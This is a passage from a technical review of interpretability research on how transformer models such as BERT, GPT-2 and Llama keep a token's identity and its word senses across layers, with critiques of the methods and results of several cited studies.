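|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| Uses closer to the wrong sense | 2.43% | 8.23% |
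| Average ratio after the trained map | 1.88 | 1.58 |
| Uses closer to the wrong sense after the trained map | 2.27% | 7.31% |

Joining the sentences lowered the average ratio at every layer. Context from the other sentence moved the word's embedding towards the wrong sense, but usually not all the way.

The error rates are far below the 29% in the earlier test. One reason is that there are only two senses to choose between here. Another is that the centroids seem to include the occurrences being tested, which moves each centroid towards them. This could exaggerate the effect of joining, because joined sentences produce new embeddings that are not part of any centroid. The exaggeration is probably small, since adding a random sentence also produces new embeddings and did not change the ratio.

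Coenen and colleagues concluded that tokens "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". The result for random sentences suggests that the mixing is more selective. The word moved towards the other sense when the added sentence used the word in that sense, but not when the added sentence was random. (A random sentence may still have moved the vector in some other direction, which the ratio would not register.)

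The trained map did not protect the word's sense from mixing. The ratio fell by 16% with the map and by 10% without it. This is plausible because a word gets its sense from context, so the directions that carry sense have to respond to context. If separate directions preserve the word's identity, they must be mostly different from the ones that carry its sense.

The experiment fits the word-region explanation, since a vector that moves from one sense of "went" towards another can remain in the region for "went". But the researchers did not measure how far the vector was from other words, so the experiment does not fully test the explanation. The added sentence also contained the same word, so a lookup would return "went" even if it mixed up the two copies.

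### Where in BERT interpretation happens

Zhao and colleagues looked for the layers of BERT-base where context contributes most to a word's interpretation. They used 34 broad classes, such as food, art and organisation, instead of WordNet's fine senses. "Airheads", for example, can be a candy or a film. For each class and layer, they trained a small neural network to decide from a word's hidden embedding whether that use of the word belonged to the class.

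The score rose with depth to almost 85 out of 100. Most of the improvement came early, including four points between layers 1 and 2, and the last two layers added very little. Brunner and colleagues found that hidden embeddings in BERT stay close to their own input embeddings up to about layer 4, so context can do much of the sorting by meaning while the word is still easy to identify by distance. The lower layers therefore fit the word-region explanation well.

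Zhao and colleagues also gave the classifiers a plain average of the token vectors in each sentence. BERT did slightly worse than this average after its first layer but 16 points better by its last, so attention does much more than average the tokens evenly. A few words on either side of the target provided most of the benefit, which matches the finding that immediate neighbours contribute the most to a hidden embedding.

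### Do all the uses of a word stay together?

Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, compared the uses of each word with other words. They ran books from Project Gutenberg through BERT-large and gave each token in the last layer a silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the Euclidean distance from the token's hidden embedding to the average embedding of its own word, and $b$ is the distance to the nearest average embedding of another word. A negative score means the token is closer to another word's average than to its own.

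The mean score was only 0.06, and 25.9% of occurrences had a negative score, including every occurrence of a tenth of the words. Words with more definitions in Wiktionary had lower scores, as one would expect if different senses spread out a word's cloud. But many occurrences of words with only one meaning also had negative scores, so ambiguity is only part of the cause.

This is serious evidence against the word-region explanation in BERT's last layer, though the test is harsh. It uses raw Euclidean distance, which also did worse than cosine distance in the recovery test on BERT, and a few dominant dimensions may distort the distances. But each occurrence also counts towards its own word's average, which favours rare words and could hide some misfits. Mickus and colleagues do not report which other words were closer. If river uses of "bank" lay near "shore", context would have moved them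 according to meaning, but if they lay near a full stop, that would suggest a different cause.

Loureiro and colleagues computed silhouette scores for senses instead of words, using 20 ambiguous words with ten examples of each sense. In BERT-large the mean score rose from 0.16 in the first layer to 0.38 in the middle, and was 0.37 in the last. RoBERTa's score rose slightly in the second half of the network, but the scores of XLNet and ALBERT fell. The 0.37 for senses and the 0.06 for words don't show that BERT separates senses better than words, because the sense score compares a handful of clearly different meanings, while the word score depends on the nearest of all the other words in the books. The sense score also uses cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance.

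### Traces of sentence position

Mickus and colleagues suspected that something unrelated to meaning also spreads out a word's uses. The residual connections carry forward the vector $v$ with which BERT marks a token's passage. Each normalisation $l$ multiplies it by a learned scale $g_l$ and divides it by a standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The last hidden embedding therefore contains the term

$$\left(\prod_l \frac{g_l}{\sigma_l}\right) \odot v$$

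where $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. The other terms also depend on $v$ and could cancel it, so the algebra alone doesn't prove that a trace remains.

Mickus and colleagues averaged each word's uses in first passages and second passages separately. The uses in each group always had a smaller mean squared distance to their own group's average than to the other group's. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it seems, because a group's average is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to its members. With ten uses in each group, chance alone would make the mean squared distance to the other group's average about 22% larger than to their own. Chance would also produce a smaller gap for more frequent words, as the researchers found.

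Their last experiment provides better evidence. They summed the token vectors of each sentence and compared the cosine similarity of sentence pairs with human ratings. On one set of pairs, the correlation was 0.48 when BERT processed the two sentences separately and 0.36 when it processed them as one input. On another set, it fell from 0.59 to 0.37. The passage vector may be responsible, but tokens in one sentence can also attend to tokens in the other when both are in the same input, which would change the sentences' vectors even without a passage vector.

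If the passage vector does affect the hidden embeddings, it would spread out those of every word. Words would not necessarily be harder to recover, because a trained linear map could discard a direction that encodes only the passage.

### Words become harder to separate with depth

Mamou, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, followed the clouds of 80 frequent words through all the layers of BERT-base, with 50 occurrences per word. They measured how easily flat boundaries can separate the clouds. Imagine giving each word a plus or a minus at random and looking for a flat boundary with every occurrence of the plus words on one side and every occurrence of the minus words on the other. The fewer dimensions the vectors have, the harder this becomes. If $P$ is the number of words and $N$ is the number of dimensions at which half of the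 random assignments still work, the capacity is

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}$$

If 80 words need 200 dimensions, for example, the capacity is 0.4. If they need 400, it is 0.2.

On ordinary text, capacity was highest at the input and fell steeply with depth. The clouds grew larger and spread in more directions, and their centres became more strongly correlated. When the researchers masked the words, capacity rose with depth instead, because BERT was predicting the missing word, but it was still lower overall than for unmasked words.

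Context did, however, make the uses of a single word easier to sort by part of speech. Mamou and colleagues looked at words that occur as at least three parts of speech. In the first layer, the words were well separated, but the grammatical uses of each word lay close together. Deeper in the network, those uses moved apart and each word's embeddings spread out. The parts of speech became easier to separate with depth for these ambiguous words, most of all in the middle layers, but harder to separate for randomly sampled words.

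Capacity can fall without the words overlapping. With 80 words in 768 dimensions, at least half of the random assignments of words to two classes would still be linearly separable as long as capacity stayed above about 0.10. The 80 words were the most frequent in the collection, and the most frequent English words are mostly function words. Other studies have found function words to be unusually sensitive to context, so the decline might be less steep for nouns.

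A second result shows why a trained probe can do well even when the clouds are more tangled. The researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise parts of speech in ordinary text. When they used 80% of the data for training, accuracy rose with depth, but when they used only 10%, it fell. The deeper layers contained the information, but the classifiers needed more examples to find it. Similarly, a recovery test that uses a map trained on plenty of data could find most tokens in a layer where raw distance is a poor guide.

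### How a word can leave its region and stay readable

The invented vectors for "bank" can show what happens as the gaps between words shrink. Every use of "bank" had a first coordinate of 4. Suppose that this shared coordinate gets smaller as context takes up more of the vector, and that "shore" has the vector (0, 0, 5). The table compares "bank" in "He fished from the bank" with the money use of "bank" and with "shore".

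| Shared coordinate of "bank" | Cosine similarity to "bank" (money) | Cosine similarity to "shore" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

When the first coordinate of "bank" is 4, the new use is clearly closer to another use of "bank", even one with a different meaning, than to "shore", so the word-region explanation works. At 2 the two similarities are almost equal, and at 1 the new use is much closer to "shore". The separate-directions explanation is needed at 1, where a linear probe can still identify the word because the first coordinate is 1 for "bank" and 0 for "shore".

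BERT seems to behave similarly. In its lower layers, context sorts the uses of a word while most hidden embeddings stay close to their own input. By the last layer of BERT-large, a quarter of the tokens are closer to another word's average than to their own word's. Brunner and colleagues still recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer of BERT-base with a trained map, but their map chose from a much shorter list of candidates, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Word regions probably explain recovery well in the lower layers and only partly in the upper ones.

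### Senses in decoders

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured the cosine distance between two uses of a word in three decoders, using about 160 pairs of homonyms (words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank"). The figures are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
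|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer again. Words whose two meanings are related, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, followed the same pattern. But the next-token predictions for the two uses kept diverging up to the last layers. Scott and colleagues concluded that late layers keep the distinction in a form that affects the output but hardly shows up in cosine similarity.

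They supported this by swapping the hidden embeddings of the two uses. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the embedding. Part of this result may be inevitable, because if the researchers read the prediction at the swapped position, a swap at the very end replaces everything the prediction depends on, whatever the embedding represents.

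It is also unclear how far the distances reflect meaning. In one example sentence, "The bank of the river was muddy", a decoder has read only "The" before it reaches "bank", so the hidden embedding of "bank" cannot reflect the river. As a check, the researchers measured the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, these distances were less than half as large as those for homonyms. But the reordered sentences share all their words, while the homonym sentences share very few. A better control would compare two uses of "bank" in the same sense in unrelated sentences. Without it, the curve could show how decoders respond to any change of context.

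The distances are surprisingly large. A distance of 0.63 is a cosine similarity of 0.37, but Holmström and colleagues found that even random pairs had an average similarity above 0.85 around the middle of the decoders they measured. The two studies used different models and texts, which may or may not explain a gap this large.

Other work supports the general shape of the curve. Scott and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues (2025), who corrected for anisotropy, also found that the senses of homonyms move apart and then partly back together in Llama and Qwen models, with the best layer varying between model families. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to study words with several meanings and found that deeper layers and the attention steps help to distinguish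 those meanings.

Scott and colleagues found the largest distances between a word's uses in the middle layers, roughly where Rizwan and colleagues had the most trouble recovering the input token. In later layers the uses moved closer together again, and recovery partly improved. Both studies included Llama 3.2 models. If context spreads a word's uses so widely that they approach other words, recovery should be poorer where the spread is wider. Testing this would require measuring spread and recovery on the same tokens, which no one seems to have done.

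## Word form against meaning in controlled comparisons

Two uses of "bank" can differ in meaning despite having the same word form, and "bank" can mean the same thing as "lender". Comparing these two kinds of pair shows whether form or meaning has more effect on a model's vectors. If meaning has more effect, a nearest-neighbour lookup should often return a synonym instead of the word itself, whereas if form does, the vectors for a word's different uses should tend to be close together, as the word-region explanation predicts.

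### Four kinds of word pair

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ran this comparison on 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from SemCor, the collection of texts with labelled word senses. For each word they chose two senses that are far apart in WordNet, with about ten sentences per sense. They then formed four kinds of pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
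| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different words | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "candle" |

They computed the average cosine similarity for each kind of pair in nine models, from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion.

Ait Hou and Hwa compared the vectors that a feed-forward step computes between its two linear maps, not hidden embeddings. Researchers call the components of these feed-forward vectors neurons. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer, while its hidden embeddings have 768 components. Ait Hou and Hwa studied why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They suspected that the concepts often just share a word, whereas the usual explanation is that the model has more concepts than neurons and has to pack them together.

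They summarised the four averages in a lexical contribution ratio:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{form}} - S_{\text{meaning}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

$S_{\text{form}}$ is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, and $S_{\text{meaning}}$ is the average for pairs that share only the meaning. The other two terms are the averages for pairs that share both and pairs that share neither. With invented similarities of 0.60 for both, 0.50 for form, 0.30 for meaning and 0.20 for neither, the ratio is (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5. A positive ratio means that shared form adds more similarity than shared meaning.

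The ratio is not the share of the similarity that comes from form. Suppose that a shared form adds $f$ to the similarity and a shared meaning adds $m$. Then

$$R = \frac{f - m}{f + m}, \qquad \frac{f}{f+m} = \frac{1+R}{2}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.30 and $m$ is 0.10, so form accounts for 75% of the added similarity although the ratio is 0.5.

This conversion works only if the two effects are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the departure from additivity was below 0.04 in every model, which they considered small. But the similarities in the largest model were small too, at 0.117 for shared form and 0.076 for shared meaning. With a ratio of 0.45, the range from "neither" to "both" was only about 0.09, so the percentages for that model are rough.

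### Form outweighs meaning in all nine models

Sharing a word produced more similarity than sharing a meaning in every model. The ratio generally fell with depth but stayed above zero:

| Model | First layer | Near the middle | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

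In GPT-2, the fall from 0.74 to 0.29 means that form's share of the added similarity dropped with depth from about 87% to 65%. Form still had nearly twice as much effect as meaning in the last layer. ELECTRA is an exception to this decline because its ratio rose again in the upper layers.

Much of this effect probably comes from the table of token vectors, which gives every use of a word the same starting vector. Ait Hou and Hwa found a ratio of 0.71 for these vectors in GPT-2. Because the first layer's ratio was slightly higher, they concluded that the model amplifies the effect of word form. However, the ratio fell to 0.63 by the second layer, and in BERT it was below the token-vector figure from the first layer on. A simpler reading is that the token vector carries the word's form and context gradually reduces the form's influence.

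The comparison also somewhat favours form, because two uses of "bank" have almost exactly the same form, while WordNet synonyms are seldom interchangeable. If "bank" and "lender" share only part of their meaning, their similarity understates the effect of a fully shared meaning. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym, although words with and without one did not differ significantly in how much a change of sense affected the similarity between their uses.

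Repeating the experiment with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences gave the same ordering of form and meaning in GPT-2, BERT-base and Pythia-1B. The ratio for GPT-2 fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a close match to the SemCor results, but the last-layer figure is almost twice the one for SemCor. The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of words, though its direction seems robust.

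### Removing the directions that carry word form

If word form occupies only a few directions, removing them should make synonyms about as similar as different senses of one word. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in four steps:

1. For each of 62 words, average the neuron vectors over the word's uses, do the same for its synonym, and subtract one average from the other. The difference mostly reflects form, since the meanings are similar.
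2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these 62 differences vary most.
3. Remove the first $k$ of these directions from every neuron vector.
4. Measure the gap between $S_{\text{form}}$ and $S_{\text{meaning}}$ again.

| Directions removed | GPT-2: gap | GPT-2: ratio | Pythia-1B: gap | Pythia-1B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
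| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, cut the ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. The paper reports these as reductions in the gap, but the gap shrank by more, about 61% and 66%. With 50 directions removed, synonyms became more alike than different senses of one word.

Another detail in the paper must be a mistake. Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing the directions raised the similarity between uses of a word in different senses and lowered that between synonyms, which would widen the gap. Swapping the signs of both changes makes the results match the reported gaps almost exactly in five of the six cases. The swapped signs would also make more sense, because removing what distinguishes a word from its synonym should bring the two together.

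The test is less demanding than it looks because the 62 differences span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 of them eliminates most of what separates these words from their synonyms. If the researchers measured the gap on the same words, a large effect was almost inevitable. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that removing a few dominant dimensions can greatly change cosines, whatever those dimensions encode. A fair comparison would remove 20 other directions of similar variance and test on new words.

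A separate experiment suggests that many GPT-2 neurons carry information about word form, and that some of them also carry information about sense. Ait Hou and Hwa trained simple classifiers on small groups of neurons. One group responded very differently to a word's two senses, another responded similarly to both, and a third was chosen at random. With each group, the classifiers identified the word form about 85% of the time. They identified the sense 91% of the time with the first group, 42% with the second and 69% with the third, though the first two figures partly reflect how the researchers selected the neurons. Word form could still lie in a small set of directions, because a direction can involve many neurons, but the result makes it less likely that removing 20 directions would erase a word's identity.

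### Do hidden embeddings follow the same order?

Ait Hou and Hwa found the same order of the four conditions in the outputs of attention heads as in the neurons. The order is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, in hidden embeddings too, because the model adds the outputs of different steps, and these can reinforce or cancel one another. They credit earlier work, including Ethayarajh's, with showing that hidden embeddings group by word before sense, but Ethayarajh compared a word's uses with random words, not with synonyms.

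The closest thing to a replication on hidden embeddings came five years earlier. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, built a collection of sentences around 57 homonyms in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Galician. For "coach" in the sense of a bus, the English sentences include these:

- "We're going to the airport by coach."
- "We're going to the airport by bus."
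- "We're going to the airport by bicycle."
- "They had to travel everywhere by bus."

A matching set uses "coach" to mean a trainer. From these sentences, Garcia formed over 3,000 triples in which two words share a sense and the third has a different one. To pass the triple most relevant here, a model must place "coach" (vehicle) closer to "bus" than to "coach" (trainer), which it can't do if form always outweighs meaning.

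Garcia concluded that the best BERT-type models trained on a single language can distinguish homonyms adequately. So when a word has unrelated meanings, context can sometimes bring a synonym closer to it than the same word used in another sense. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with the results for neurons, because the order of averages over 407 words can hold even if many individual words reverse it. Garcia's homonyms are also the clearest cases of ambiguity, so context should separate their senses especially well.

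The success may come more from shared context than from shared meaning. Garcia found that words with different meanings lie very close together when they occur in similar sentences, like "bus" and "bicycle" in the example. A synonym in the same sentence would therefore be close even if the model had learned little about its meaning. The collection can control for this because it also places synonyms in different sentences. A repeat of the four-way comparison on hidden embeddings would need the same control.

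*RAW-C* (2021), another collection of ambiguous words in context, supports part of the order. In BERT and ELMo, the cosine distance between two uses of a word was about 0.10 smaller when they had the same sense. *RAW-C* compared only uses of the same word, so it does not show whether synonyms were closer.

### Reading form and meaning with different maps

Word form can dominate the distance between embeddings even when meaning is easy to extract from them. In an invented example, the first two coordinates of each hidden embedding carry meaning and the third carries form. "Coach" the vehicle is (1, 0, 2), "coach" the trainer is (0, 1, 2) and "bus" is (1, 0, −2). The Euclidean distance from "coach" the vehicle to "coach" the trainer is about 1.4, while the distance to "bus" is 4, even though "bus" has the same meaning coordinates.

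| Coordinates used | Distance between the two uses of "coach" | Distance from "coach" the vehicle to "bus" |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.41 | 4 |
| First two (meaning) | 1.41 | 0 |
| Third (form) | 0 | 4 |

When all coordinates are included, distance reflects form more than meaning. A map that keeps only the first two coordinates brings "coach" and "bus" together, while a map that keeps the third can identify the word. The separate-directions explanation holds only if a real model has something like this second map.

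Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found maps of both kinds for the hidden embeddings of Llama-2-7b. They started from two groups of attention heads that earlier work had identified. Token heads copy the exact wording of earlier text, whereas concept heads copy the meaning of a word. What a head can write depends on its value matrix $V$ and its output matrix $O$, so the researchers added up the products of these matrices for the 80 strongest heads in a group:

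$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

Multiplying a hidden embedding by $L$ extracts the kind of information that the group usually copies.

They then tested analogies by vector arithmetic. If the relation between capitals and countries is a consistent direction, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should land nearest to "Beijing". Accuracy was 80% with the concept map and 47% with unmodified hidden embeddings. The token map worked better for changes of spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" to get "dancing". Candidates came only from the words in the same task, which made the lookup much easier than searching the whole vocabulary.

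Each map used all 4,096 dimensions, but accuracy held up when the researchers kept only its 256 strongest directions. Two sets of this size could fit without overlapping, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that the sets are separate, and both maps could turn singular nouns into plurals. They also did not test whether the directions for form stay the same when a word's context changes.

Models also appear to use the two kinds of information separately. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) recorded the outputs of concept heads while a model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them into a run where the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word, so the heads had transferred the word's meaning without its Italian form.

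This is stronger evidence of separation than a successful probe, because the intervention changed one thing in the output and left the other intact. But it concerns only what certain heads write during translation, so a token's identity could still share directions with its meaning in the hidden embedding those heads read from.

### Sentences that share words but not meaning

Rizwan and colleagues, whose token probe found a mid-depth dip in recovery, also compared form with meaning in whole sentences. Each test item has an anchor sentence $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $d$ that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. One item looks like this:

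- **Anchor:** "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- **Paraphrase:** "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- **Distractor:** "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

A layer passes if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With $\delta$ for distance, the success rate over $N$ items is

$$\mathrm{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,p,d)} \mathbb{1}\left[\delta_\ell(a,p) < \min\{\delta_\ell(a,d),\ \delta_\ell(p,d)\}\right]$$

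where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the distances were in random order, the rate would be one third. The researchers scaled all vectors to length 1 first, so this measure gives the same order as cosine similarity.

They represented each sentence by a single vector, either the average of its tokens' hidden embeddings or the hidden embedding of its last token. Averaging favours the distractor for a simple reason. If two sentences have $n$ tokens each and their tokens line up, the difference between their averages is

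$$\bar h(a) - \bar h(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i(a) - h_i(d)\right)$$

Another item changes "open" to "closed" in a nine-word description. If context had no effect, the eight shared words would cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, and the averages would differ by only a ninth of the difference between the vectors for "open" and "closed". The child sentences contain the same words in a different order, so without context or position their averages would be identical. Such failures are therefore expected if token embeddings still mostly reflect word identity, but they do not show that an individual word is closer to another use of itself than to a synonym.

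The items came from two collections. CounterFact supplied 125,000 comparisons based on unfinished factual statements, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from". The paraphrase keeps the name and changes the wording, while the distractor keeps the wording and changes the name. SugarCrepe++ supplied 4,752 sets of image captions, including the examples about the child and the pizza boxes.

The base Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models usually separated paraphrases from distractors better with averaged vectors than with last-token vectors, especially on CounterFact. The success rate with averaged vectors often dipped around the middle of the network and then recovered. With last-token vectors, it rose slowly or not at all over the same layers and improved more clearly only in the later ones.

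Models with instruction training gave almost the same results as those without it up to about mid-depth. After that, their success rose faster, so the extra training seems to have changed mainly the later layers. Failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common even in those layers.

Training a model to place texts with similar meanings together reduces the influence of shared words but does not remove it. The two embedding models trained this way were almost perfect on CounterFact, but this is weak evidence that they ignore form. The paraphrase shares a name with the anchor and the distractor doesn't, so a model could pass by matching names. On SugarCrepe++, the two models did best when the distractor changed the main object, and did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

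### Where form and meaning both weaken

Rizwan and colleagues found tokens hardest to recover in the middle layers, about 40% to 60% of the way through the network. Most of their tests of sentence meaning also gave weak results there. Scores for classification, retrieval and similarity improved again near the top, but reranking scores barely changed with depth and clustering scores generally improved.

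The researchers also trained probes to choose among the 1,000 most frequent word senses in SemCor from the hidden embeddings of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Accuracy dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered, but it was no higher in the late layers than in the early ones. In Scott and colleagues' models, by contrast, the uses of ambiguous words were furthest apart in the middle layers. The models' differences may explain this, but context could also move a word's uses far apart in ways that have little to do with sense.

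The mid-depth weakness conflicts with an influential account of where models represent meaning best. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Skean and colleagues (2025) argued that transformers compress a text towards the middle layers and then expand it again, and that the compressed layers contain the strongest representations. The argument relies on a measure called prompt entropy. For a text of $T$ tokens, let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$ be the fractions of the hidden embeddings' total squared length that fall along a set of perpendicular principal directions. The entropy is

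$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mu_i \log \mu_i$$

It is zero if all the embeddings lie along one line and $\log T$ if they spread equally in $T$ directions.

Rizwan and colleagues found the same drop in entropy, but the strongest representations were in mid-to-late layers, after entropy had started to rise. Near the lowest entropy, meaning was weakly represented and distractors interfered most. A fall in entropy cannot fully explain this weakness, because KaLM, the embedding model in which every token can attend to every other, had a similar dip in meaning although its entropy stayed roughly constant.

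Low entropy may not indicate useful compression. The formula does not subtract the mean vector, so anisotropy alone can lower the entropy. Ten orthogonal vectors of equal length have an entropy of 2.30. If every pair instead has a cosine of 0.9, the entropy drops to 0.50, even if the vectors differ in ten equally informative ways apart from their shared component. Random pairs of vectors in the middle layers of many recent decoders have cosines of that size.

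Anisotropy could also distort the triplet test, which used uncorrected vectors. It is less likely to explain the dips in the probe results, since a trained probe can learn to ignore a direction that the vectors share. In both sets of results, the last layer is not reliably the best. The results differ for the middle layers, which may be partly because the models and tasks were different. Comparing them directly would require running both sets of tests on the same models.

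### Feeding the token into every layer

If later layers lose information about the token's identity, one remedy is to supply it again. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) trained decoders that receive the token's identity at every layer instead of only at the input.

Their motivation is a problem they call contextual collapse. Two different tokens $u$ and $v$ have collapsed at layer $\ell$ if their hidden embeddings, averaged over many contexts, are no more than a small distance $\delta$ apart:

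$$\lVert h_u^{(\ell)} - h_v^{(\ell)} \rVert \le \delta$$

A test for collapse measured the distance between pairs of tokens placed in otherwise identical sentences, using a standard model with one billion parameters. The pairs were confusable words such as "their" and "there", numbers such as 1847 and 1851, and rare words such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". For all of these, the distance stayed near zero in most layers and grew only towards the end.

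Collapse would limit what a feed-forward step can do. If a step can enlarge a difference by at most a factor $L$, and a task needs outputs that are $C$ apart, then the error on at least one of the two tokens is no smaller than

$$\frac{C - L\delta}{2}$$

For example, the error is at least 0.75 when $C = 2$, $L = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$. A larger $L$ would reduce this error but also amplify small, irrelevant differences between other tokens.

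Jaiswal and colleagues go further and argue that once the middle layers erase a distinction, it is permanently lost. Their own measurements contradict this. In a decoder, the text before the tested token is the same in both sentences, so only the token itself can make the hidden embeddings at that position differ. If the two embeddings became identical at one layer, they would stay identical at every later layer. They separate again near the end, so the distinction must have survived, and the "collapsed" tokens are close but still distinguishable. The distances are also raw Euclidean distances, so a small distance in an early layer may partly reflect short vectors.

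In the modified design, each token has a row in each of $K$ additional tables. At every layer, the model adds a weighted combination of these rows to the hidden embedding:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \tilde h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}(\tilde n^{(\ell)}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^{(\ell)} M_k(v)$$

Here $\tilde h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector after attention, $\tilde n^{(\ell)}$ is its normalised copy, and $M_k(v)$ is the row for token $v$ in table $k$. The model computes the weights $\alpha_k^{(\ell)}$ from the current hidden embedding. Part of the weight can go to an empty table, which adds nothing.

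The change produced modest but fairly consistent gains. This table gives the average score on eight standard tests, including common-sense reasoning and science questions:

| Model size | Standard model | With 8 extra tables | With 24 extra tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 million | 59.7 | 60.7 | not reported |
| 1 billion | 61.4 | 63.0 | 63.7 |
| 3 billion | 67.2 | 68.3 | not reported |

One test of yes-or-no questions accounts for about two fifths of the 2.3-point gain in the billion-parameter model with 24 tables. Measures of next-token prediction improved more evenly as the researchers added tables. With eight tables, prediction loss fell by 9.0% for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 2.4% for the most common tenth. The distance between the tested token pairs also increased, mainly from the middle layers onwards.

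It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from restoring lost identity, because the 24 tables also give rare tokens more trainable parameters. These could help even if a standard model had no trouble distinguishing rare tokens. The tables contain about 6.3 billion numbers, several times as many as the rest of the model. A useful control would supply the same tables only at the input.

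In another experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues switched off the extra input at one layer at a time in a trained 24-layer model. Switching it off at the first layer made the model break down completely. At the second layer, doing so raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 8% to 13%. The increase was below about 2% at any single layer from the fifth to the thirteenth, then peaked again at the fourteenth. They infer that the token's identity persists for several layers before it must be supplied again. The fourteenth layer is 58% of the way through the network, within the region where Rizwan and colleagues found tokens hardest to recover. This may be a coincidence, since the models differ and a model trained with repeated inputs may depend on them in ways that a standard one does not.

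### Closeness or separate directions

These comparisons give the closeness explanation little support. In the GPT-2 removal test, the figures from before any directions were removed imply that sharing a form added about 0.15 to the cosine similarity, while sharing a meaning added only about 0.03. If being related adds a similarly small amount, the closeness of related context words can do little to keep the mixture near a token. But synonyms are similar words rather than related ones, so a full test would also need related pairs, such as "cup" and "coffee", taken from different sentences so that they do not share a context.

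When similar tokens lie close together, as in the collapse experiments, their closeness makes them harder to tell apart. The two-word model predicted this effect.

The separate-directions explanation is better supported, because different linear maps can extract form and meaning from the same hidden embedding. The mid-depth dip counts against the simplest version, in which the same directions preserve a token's identity from the first layer to the last. Models may instead move this information to different directions or make it harder to extract for a few layers.

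None of the experiments identifies directions that both carry a token's identity and remain stable when its context changes. One could look for such directions by comparing the same words in many contexts, then remove those directions from the hidden embeddings of words not used in the search and try to recover the tokens. If these are the directions that preserve identity, recovery should fail when they are removed, but not when the same number of other directions with similar variance are removed. Most tokens should also be recoverable from these directions alone, including tokens in lists of unrelated words.
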